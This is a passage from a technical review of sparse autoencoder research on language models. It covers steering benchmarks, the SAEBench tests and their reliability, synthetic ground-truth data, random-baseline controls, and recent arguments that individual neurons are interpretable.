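If a feature's description says little about its effect, choosing features by description should give poor steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, found that it did. They took 500 concepts for each layer they tested from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, they steered the matching feature while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model then rated the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

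score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives zero. A fluent answer that ignores the concept therefore scores zero, as does one that repeats the concept endlessly. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part of the benchmark on Gemma 2 9B with and without their filter:

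| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activation vectors with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
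| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the scores that Wu and colleagues reported. But Arad and colleagues' own rerun without the filter scored much higher than those, perhaps because it used different instructions or because the judge is inconsistent. Compared with that rerun, the filter raised the score by 86 per cent in layer 20 and 21 per cent in layer 31. The filter also drops the concepts attached to low-scoring features, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to steer towards them. The other methods' averages include those concepts.

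Jørgensen and Hansen questioned the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts by topic, and matched each tag to features active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag. After removing rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches for each site. Steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several sites but remained below prompting.

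Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which is surprising given the results of Arad and colleagues. One possible reason is that a feature active throughout posts about baseball represents a topic, which affects what comes next more than a single word like "primary" does. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues used the same strength for all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen's labels were easier, since prompting also scored higher on them, and they did not retrain LoRA on the new concepts, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The concept rating alone provides better evidence. On that rating, accurate labels closed most of the gap between steering and prompting.

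AxBench may also understate how well steering methods work in general. Jørgensen and Hansen found several texts that clearly contained the intended topic but had received a concept rating of zero. In a small trial, students tended to give higher scores than the language model on some ratings, though there was no clear sign that the model's ratings were biased towards one method over another.

A single feature may also be too small a unit for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features most correlated with a behaviour did not give the best steering. Features with directions similar to that of a probe for the behaviour steered about equally well, which suggests that related features produced by splitting are worth including.

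Together, these studies address part of the criticism. Many AxBench features had labels that did not describe their effect, and selecting or labelling features more carefully improves the results considerably. SAE steering still does not match prompting in any of these studies, although Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train models to follow instructions.

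### Do interpretable SAEs steer better?

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, it takes the average interpretability score from SAEBench and the average steering score from AxBench, and measures their agreement by Kendall's rank correlation. Leaving ties aside, this is

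τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

The correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one steers better about 65 per cent of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and disappeared among those with hundreds of active features, though each group had only 15 SAEs.

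The study then selects features by how much they change the model's confidence. Confidence here is the average of −log p over the k most likely next tokens, which is low when those tokens are all fairly probable and high when some of them are very improbable. Features that change it most in either direction are candidates for steering:

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
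| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new method did best on all three models. But the researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so some of the improvement may come from that choice.

The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering score from selection was −0.07. The study concludes that interpretability hardly matters for the features that steer best, but the correlation doesn't establish this because it doesn't use the final steering scores. If selection raised one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.20 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40, both scores would double, so interpretability would not predict the gain. The more interpretable SAE would still steer twice as well.

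## Scores for a whole autoencoder and how reliable they are

Researchers who design SAEs want to know which of two dictionaries is better overall, as well as whether a single feature's label is accurate. Many scores compare dictionaries, but they often disagree, and some are much noisier than others.

### Reconstruction at a given L0

The most common score is how well an SAE reconstructs activation vectors. This depends on L0, because more active features per token almost always allow a better reconstruction. Researchers therefore train each design at several levels of sparsity and compare the curves of reconstruction quality against L0. Good reconstruction is trivial if L0 can be very high. For example, in SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use principal component analysis as a baseline, treating each component as a feature. It reconstructs every vector perfectly, but nearly all the components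 are active on every token.

Larger dictionaries also reconstruct better. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, their main dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79 per cent of the loss, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5 per cent.

The missing 5.5 per cent may still include much of the model's behaviour. Loss is an average over all tokens, so an ability that the model seldom needs has little effect on it. In the example in the first section, the loss is 3.0 for the untouched model and 11.0 with the activation vector set to zero. If a reconstruction destroys an ability the model needs on one token in 200, and the loss on those tokens rises by 4, the average loss rises by only 0.02 and the loss recovered is still 99.75 per cent. A score of 94.5 per cent is consistent with 22 such failures. The reconstruction may therefore leave out rare behaviour, such as deception,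 that someone is trying to find.

### The tests in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most work on new SAE designs reported little besides reconstruction. SAEBench has eight tests, which together take up to about two hours per SAE. They ran it on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, each with about 4,000 to 65,000 features.

One of the eight tests is loss recovered, and three more use methods from earlier sections. The sparse probing test averages the accuracy of small classifiers over 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession or a programming language. The absorption test measures how much of a word's first-letter information is outside the main features for that letter. In the automated interpretation test, GPT-4o-mini describes 1,000 live features and predicts which of 14 passages activate each one. Ten of the 14 are random passages, so always answering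 "no" would be correct about 71 per cent of the time, which makes a score of 0.84 less impressive.

The other four tests change features and observe the effect. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a deliberately flawed classifier. For example, the researchers train a classifier to separate professors from nurses, but show it only male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender along with profession. They then set the features most relevant to gender to zero and test the classifier on all four combinations:

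SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_fair − A_biased)

A_biased and A_ablated are the classifier's accuracy before and after the change, and A_fair is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.77 and the fair classifier reaches 0.95, SCR is 0.12/0.30 = 0.40. A high score suggests that a few features hold the gender information but little of the profession information.

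Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) applies the same idea to datasets with several classes. The researchers train one classifier per class, remove the features most relevant to one class, and see which classifiers suffer:

TPP = (average fall in accuracy for the targeted class) − (average fall for the other classes)

If removing the "dentist" features lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 0.12 and the other classifiers' accuracy by 0.03, the difference is 0.09. SCR and TPP both depend on the number of features removed. Karvonen and colleagues report results for 5 to 500 features and focus on 20, which is few enough for a person to inspect by hand.

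RAVEL tests whether one fact about an entity can be edited without changing others. The researchers copy the activations of selected features from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the intended change succeeds and how often other facts stay the same. An edit with no effect would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so 0.5 is a more useful reference point than zero. A supervised method that learned its own directions reached 0.87.

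The unlearning test sets features related to dangerous biology to negative values, then checks whether the model gets biology questions wrong while still answering questions on other subjects correctly.

### Whether better reconstruction brings better scores

Karvonen and colleagues found that reconstruction quality did not reliably predict the other scores. Among SAEs with 65,000 features and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, and Matryoshka came fifth of the seven designs. Yet Matryoshka SAEs were best or nearly best on five of the eight tests at the usual levels of sparsity. There is still a weak relation, since the standard ReLU design reconstructed worst and also came last on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP.

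Larger dictionaries scored better on loss recovered and interpretability, but most designs did worse on absorption and SCR as they grew. Feature splitting is a likely reason, because it spreads one concept across more features. Removing 20 features also changes a smaller share of a large dictionary, which could explain some of the decline. However, most designs still got worse with size when the researchers removed other numbers of features. They trained every SAE on the same amount of text, so some of the larger ones may have needed more training.

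No single L0 was best either. Sparser SAEs were often easier to interpret, while SAEs with more active features did better on reconstruction, absorption, RAVEL and TPP. The researchers suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They decline to combine the test results into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

An SAE can also score well because of a flaw. In the first version of SAEBench, standard ReLU SAEs showed little absorption. After Karvonen and colleagues improved how they trained these SAEs, ReLU SAEs showed the most absorption of the designs compared. The researchers believe the earlier ones had seemed better because many of their features were dead.

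### Scoring the same SAE twice

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin, who also co-wrote SAEBench, audited six of the tests. One of them, sae-probes, is a later addition that replaces the five datasets of the original probing test with the 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues used. Chanin repeated tests on the same SAE, tracked the scores during training, and compared them with the ground truth on synthetic data.

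For the first check, Chanin ran each test five times on a published SAE with 65,000 features, changing only the random seed. Any variation in the scores therefore comes from the test:

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
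| RAVEL, intended change only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

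The last column applies when someone runs a test once on each of two SAEs. Both scores are noisy, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × s, where s is the standard deviation in the table. The 95 per cent threshold is

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s

The factor 2.78 comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

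Suppose that one SAE scores 0.839 on automated interpretation and another scores 0.850. The difference of 0.011 is below the threshold of 0.016, so it could easily be noise. Averaging three runs of each SAE would lower the threshold to 2.78 × √(2/3) × 0.004, or about 0.009, and the same difference would then count as reliable. (Chanin gives a lower multiple for three runs, 1.6 × s instead of 2.27 × s, but 1.6 is the value for a precisely known s.)

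The threshold for automated interpretation is fairly small. Van der Ben and colleagues found the scores of individual features unreliable, but much of the noise averages out over 1,000 features. TPP's threshold is much larger relative to its scores. With 50 features removed, two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the average score to reach the threshold.

### Scores during training

Even a reliable difference between two SAEs does not show that one design is better, because retraining the same design would give a different SAE. Chanin's second check covers both this variation and how scores change during training.

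Chanin first trained four very different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at up to 28 points during training. Most scores improved, but TPP with 50 or more features removed declined in all four SAEs, and SCR with 10 features removed declined in both BatchTopK ones. Chanin considers a declining score a clear sign of a faulty test, though training could also make an SAE worse at keeping concepts apart, for example through absorption. But TPP with 10 or fewer features removed rose in the same four SAEs, so whether training seems to help or harm depends on the number of features removed, which is an arbitrary setting.

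To measure how clearly each test separated the four SAEs, Chanin divided the spread between their scores by how much the scores fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was about 14 for squared reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 4.2 for the original probing test with one feature, and 1.8 for automated interpretation.

Chanin then ran a comparison closer to everyday research, training four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished differences between the variants from the effects of seed and checkpoint. These were three measures of reconstruction, the share of live features, the overall RAVEL score, and sae-probes with one and with five features. With 10 features removed, the best-scoring variant on both SCR and TPP was different for each of the three seeds.

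The variants may have been about equally good in everything but reconstruction, in which case no test could have separated them. Even so, a researcher who trained each variant once and ran SCR would have found a winner, and training with another seed would probably have produced a different one.

### Synthetic data with known features

A steady score may still measure the wrong thing. Researchers can check this with synthetic data, because they know which features went into each activation vector and can see whether an SAE has learned them. This gives them an independent measure of the SAE's quality to compare with the score.

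*SynthSAEBench* uses data with 16,384 ground-truth features in vectors of 768 entries. On average, about 34 features are active in each vector. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a child can fire only if its parent does and siblings never fire together. The features also have weak random correlations. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because a language model presumably has more true features than any SAE can hold.

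One measure of success is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which despite its name is an average of cosine similarities. It pairs each SAE feature with a different ground-truth feature so as to make the total similarity as high as possible, and then averages over the n pairs:

MCC = (|cos(d_1, g_1)| + … + |cos(d_n, g_n)|) / n

Here d_j is a decoder direction and g_j is the ground-truth direction paired with it. Suppose that SAE feature A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with two ground-truth features, and SAE feature B has cosines of 0.7 and 0.1 with them. A and B are both closest to the first ground-truth feature, but only one of them can be paired with it. The best pairing matches B with the first and A with the second, for an MCC of (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75.

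The MCC evaluates only the features' directions. To test whether features fire at the right times, the benchmark calculates each SAE feature's F1 as a detector of the ground-truth feature it most resembles, then averages the scores.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor explained variance, the same combination that Karvonen and colleagues found on a language model. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose active features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. This gave them the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1.

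When the researchers packed the same number of features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. The other designs explained less of the variance. When directions overlap more, more combinations of the wrong directions can build a given vector, and a more thorough search is better at finding those combinations. A design can therefore improve its reconstruction by exploiting interference between features.

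### Checking the tests against the truth

For the third check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, from five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests. A probing task might ask whether ground-truth feature 1,347 is active, or whether either of two features is. If a test works, SAEs with a higher MCC or F1 should score higher on it. These are the rank correlations:

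| Test | With MCC | With F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for one ground-truth feature, k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing for one ground-truth feature, k = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing for combinations of features, k = 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, 10 features removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

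Sparse probing scores track the MCC fairly well but don't clearly separate good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 features, nearly every SAE detected single ground-truth features with over 99 per cent accuracy, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP with 10 features removed is unrelated to the MCC and negatively related to F1.

Chanin advises against using either TPP or SCR. The evidence against SCR is more mixed, because it correlates positively with the MCC when one removes 20 features or fewer, and 20 is the number that Karvonen and colleagues emphasised. But even with 10 removed, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the ground-truth features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On three variants of the synthetic data, with five SAEs each, SCR's correlation with the MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Nobody knows which variant a language model most resembles, or therefore how far to trust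 SCR there.

Matryoshka SAEs did well on five tests, including SCR and TPP. The evidence for their lead in SAEBench therefore comes mainly from absorption, which Chanin did not audit, and from RAVEL and sparse probing.

Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable test overall, and credits its many datasets and the way it tunes each classifier. It has a large blind spot, however. In another experiment, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a published SAE, so that each feature fired as before but added some other feature's vector to the reconstruction:

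| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 |

Probing and automated interpretation depend only on when features fire, so a high score on them is no evidence that the decoder directions are right. Steering and logit weights do depend on those directions. SCR did detect the damage, so a test too erratic to rank similar SAEs may still detect a badly broken one.

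### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests more directly whether good reconstruction implies the right features. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each vector from about 20 of them. They gave each SAE 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so that it could in principle match the data exactly. They then looked for the SAE feature closest to each ground-truth feature. At a cutoff of 0.8 for the cosine similarity, the results were:

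| Design | Recovered, all features equally common | Recovered, frequencies varied |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all features were equally common, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance, even though one of them, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Twenty well-chosen directions can rebuild much of a 100-dimensional vector even if none of them matches a true feature.

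In the second setting, the most common feature fired about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, and all four designs recovered almost only common features. The most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all firings, and the most common 43 per cent account for nearly 99 per cent. TopK therefore missed mostly features that hardly ever fire, while the other designs missed features responsible for nearly half of all firings. Explained variance did not reveal this difference, because it was about 71 per cent for all four designs.

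The researchers suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active features leaves less room for alternative solutions. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the failure of BatchTopK, which has the same limit on average. The true number of active features also varied from vector to vector, which should have favoured BatchTopK. TopK's advantage did not carry over to a language model, where TopK SAEs were no further ahead of partly random controls than other designs were.

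### How closely synthetic data resembles a language model

*SynthSAEBench* presents its data as a best case. Every ground-truth feature is a single direction, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails on this data is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument holds only if the data is not harder in some other way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* similarly calls its data simplified, because its features fire independently.

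That data is probably harder than a language model's activations in one respect, because its features overlap more. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour. The figure is about 0.15 in *SynthSAEBench*, which estimates that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would overlap by a similar amount. This crowding may partly explain the very low recovery rates.

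Crowding cannot be the whole explanation, because TopK also came first when *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested the designs on the SynthSAEBench data. At an L0 of 20, the average similarity between a ground-truth feature and the closest SAE feature was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four designs. *SynthSAEBench* had ranked Matryoshka first on the same data, but it used a different measure of similarity, did not test plain TopK, and adapted the Matryoshka training to reduce dead features. So even when the true features are known, the ranking of designs can depend on how one trains and scores them.

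The SynthSAEBench data is also easier than a language model in at least one way. Its rarest features fire about once in 2,000 vectors, while many features in the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues fired less than once in 100,000 tokens. SynthSAEBench acknowledges that the number of features and the strength of their correlations are guesses, and that real models may have properties nobody has thought to include. The data does reproduce several patterns from language models, including the gap between SAE features and supervised probes and the nearly equal performance of JumpReLU and BatchTopK. That makes it useful for finding specific faults, such as Matching Pursuit's use of overlapping directions, which researchers can then test for in a language model.

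## How trained features compare with random ones and with neurons

Researchers cannot check an SAE against a language model's true features, but they can compare it with a control, such as a dictionary with random directions. If the SAE has an interpretability score of 0.90 and the random dictionary scores 0.88 on the same test, learning the directions has added only 0.02, even though 0.90 is far above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

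The right control depends on the question. Comparing a fully trained SAE with one that has some weights frozen at random values shows how much the score depends on training those weights. Comparing it with an SAE trained on a language model with random weights shows how much the score depends on what the language model has learned. Comparing SAE features with the model's neurons shows whether the SAE makes the model easier to interpret.

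### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares trained SAEs with three partly random baselines. The frozen-decoder baseline keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value and trains the encoder as usual. The frozen-encoder baseline keeps the encoder directions random and trains only the firing thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen-decoder baseline lets each decoder direction move, but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or higher.

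The researchers trained these on two layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, and one layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,072. The results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three seeds, were:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
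| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The interpretability test had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 features from each SAE and then predict which of 100 passages each feature fired on. Each feature fired on half of its passages. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 (the abstract gives 0.87) and the trained one scored 0.90.

No single baseline does well on every test, although the paper concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs. Its headline figures use the best baseline for each test, which is the frozen decoder for probing (0.69 against 0.72 for the trained SAE) and the soft-frozen decoder for the other three. The soft-frozen SAE leaves 45 per cent more variance unexplained than the trained one, and its five-feature probes misclassify 28 per cent of texts, compared with 15 per cent for the trained SAE's. The frozen decoder scores 0.55 on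 editing, barely above the 0.50 expected from an edit with no effect.

Across both models and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs scored significantly higher on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30. With only three seeds per SAE, some of the other comparisons may have been too noisy to reveal a real difference. The editing scores at the other two layers are also uninformative, because even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, which a baseline that did nothing would nearly match.

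### How random the baselines are

All three baselines learn something. With the frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each feature should fire, and interpretability and probing scores depend only on when features fire, as Chanin's experiment with shuffled decoder directions showed. The random decoder directions behind the probing score of 0.69 were drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the activation vectors, so they favour the directions in which those vectors vary most. With uniformly random directions instead, the probing score was 0.67 and explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

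The frozen encoder is a stricter control for interpretability, because a random direction determines which texts activate each feature most. Only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7, while the average trained feature scored 0.90. The interpretability score therefore does distinguish learned firing patterns from random ones, but imperfectly, because the random features that scored above 0.7 were also fairly easy to describe.

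The soft-frozen decoder gets the best scores, and it is the least random of the three. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and u any direction at right angles to it. Training can move the feature to

d = 0.8·r + 0.6·u

This vector has a length of 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with u, and the closest of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09. The limit therefore allows far more alignment than chance would produce.

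The paper argues that these features can hardly align with real ones. It calculates that the probability of a given direction having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any random starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match, but a partial match can be useful, especially when features work in groups. Suppose 16 features each have a learned component of 0.6 along the same direction u and fire with a magnitude of 1. Their learned parts add up to 0.6 × 16 = 9.6. Their random parts, each 0.8 long, point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving a vector about 0.8 × √16 = 3.2 long. The sum therefore has a cosine of 0.95 with u, although each feature's cosine is only about 0.6. The causal editing test can use such groups because it learns which features to copy from one entity to another and can select many.

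The researchers also tried stricter limits. The frozen decoder with uniformly random directions, which cannot move at all, completes the series:

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Largest possible learned component | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
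| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The paper's description of the probing and editing scores as largely stable under tighter limits fits the first three rows, but the editing score drops sharply when the directions cannot move. It exceeds 0.50 by 0.18 when the learned component is at most 0.31, and by only 0.06 when there is none, so a small amount of learning accounts for most of the editing success. The probing score shows no such drop, as expected, because probing does not use the decoder.

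The soft-frozen result is therefore poor evidence that random directions work as well as learned ones, but good evidence that a high editing score does not validate individual directions. At least 64 per cent of the squared length of every soft-frozen direction lies along its random start, which the score does not reflect. It would be mostly wrong to treat one of those directions as the model's own direction for a concept.

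The researchers suspect that ordinary SAEs have the same problem. After a tenth of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.82, close to its final value of 0.86, but the cosines between its decoder directions and their random starts were still concentrated near 0.8. The directions may have moved much further during the rest of training, when explained variance was improving only slowly. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, and recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design.

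### Language models with random weights

Bricken and colleagues used a different control in 2023. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which destroys whatever the model has learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Most of this SAE's features responded to a single token, and its features' automated interpretability scores differed clearly from those of the trained model's features.

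Two years later, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found no such separation in larger models. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors a model first uses to represent each token. A third used the model's weights from before training. As a negative control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

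Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 features from each SAE, then scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the negative control scored close to chance. Explained variance in the randomised versions was also generally closer to the trained model's than to the negative control's. Loss recovered could not serve as a comparison, because a randomised model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

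A random network can produce interpretable features because it does not erase its input. If an activation vector is a sum of two directions g_1 and g_2 with strengths z_1 and z_2, multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

W(z_1·g_1 + z_2·g_2) = z_1·Wg_1 + z_2·Wg_2

The result is still a sum of two directions with the same strengths. If the original directions represented particular tokens, so do the new ones, and an SAE can find them. Real networks also have non-linear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that these steps may add sparse structure: the outputs of a small random network were fairly sparse even when its inputs were Gaussian noise. They did not determine whether preserving the input's sparse structure or adding more matters most in a transformer.

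To see whether the features differed in kind, they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, in the examples where it fires most strongly, then

token entropy = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that fires only on "return" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, which fits the idea that later features respond to more abstract properties. It tended to be lower in the randomised models and did not rise in the same way.

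The two studies therefore agree that SAEs on random models mainly find features for single tokens, but differ on whether an interpretability score reveals this. Model size probably explains part of the difference. Heap and colleagues also got relatively low scores for randomised versions of their smallest models, and the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew. They suggest that larger dictionaries have more specific features, which are easier to describe. Their dictionaries had 64 features for every entry in the activation vector, or 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionaries could give every token its own feature.

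The studies also trained SAEs on different parts of the model. Bricken and colleagues used neuron activations, while Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. That total starts with the token's embedding, so token features should be easier to find there than in neurons.

A randomised model's high score is accurate, because its features do track tokens. But an SAE on a trained model could earn the same average with token features alone. Heap and colleagues do not claim that trained models yield nothing more, and they cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Their entropy measure suggests the same for language, though a feature can fire on many tokens without representing anything abstract. A feature that fires on eight arbitrary words has the same entropy as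 one that fires on eight synonyms.

### Human ratings of features and neurons

The belief that SAE features are much easier to interpret than neurons rests partly on another experiment by Bricken and colleagues. One of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons from the one-layer model without knowing which were which, using examples from different intervals of each unit's activation range. The rubric, scored out of 14, covered the rater's confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the tokens that the unit promoted. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about a typical neuron.

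The blinding makes this good evidence about that model. But the model had one layer and 512 neurons, and the rater judged each unit from a display of examples, without running experiments on it. Neurons in a larger model might be more specialised, and a more thorough investigation might find patterns that the rater missed.

### The case for neurons in 2026

Several researchers now argue that neurons in larger models are mostly interpretable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in many recent models can be negative or positive. In the 2023 OpenAI study that introduced simulation scoring, Cammarata and colleagues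 found only about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

The 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, fires weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata argues that most apparent polysemanticity arises as neurons extend to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A rater who saw only the first and last patterns would probably call the neuron polysemantic. Counting them as one job means treating a chain of related patterns as a single concept, and a long enough chain could connect almost anything.

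Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study also from Goodfire. In each layer of this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few small groups of neurons, called experts. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neuron activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

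The argument for judging the Golden Gate Bridge feature by its strong activations was that weak ones have less effect on the model. This experiment tests that idea for neurons by removing weak activations in all layers at once. Doing so reduces performance only slightly on average, though it could still damage abilities that the model rarely needs.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output. They sorted its strong activations into "modes", each with a different function. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Agents that could run experiments wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

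| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulate its strong activations token by token | Undoes 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write text that fires the neuron | Fires it more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text |

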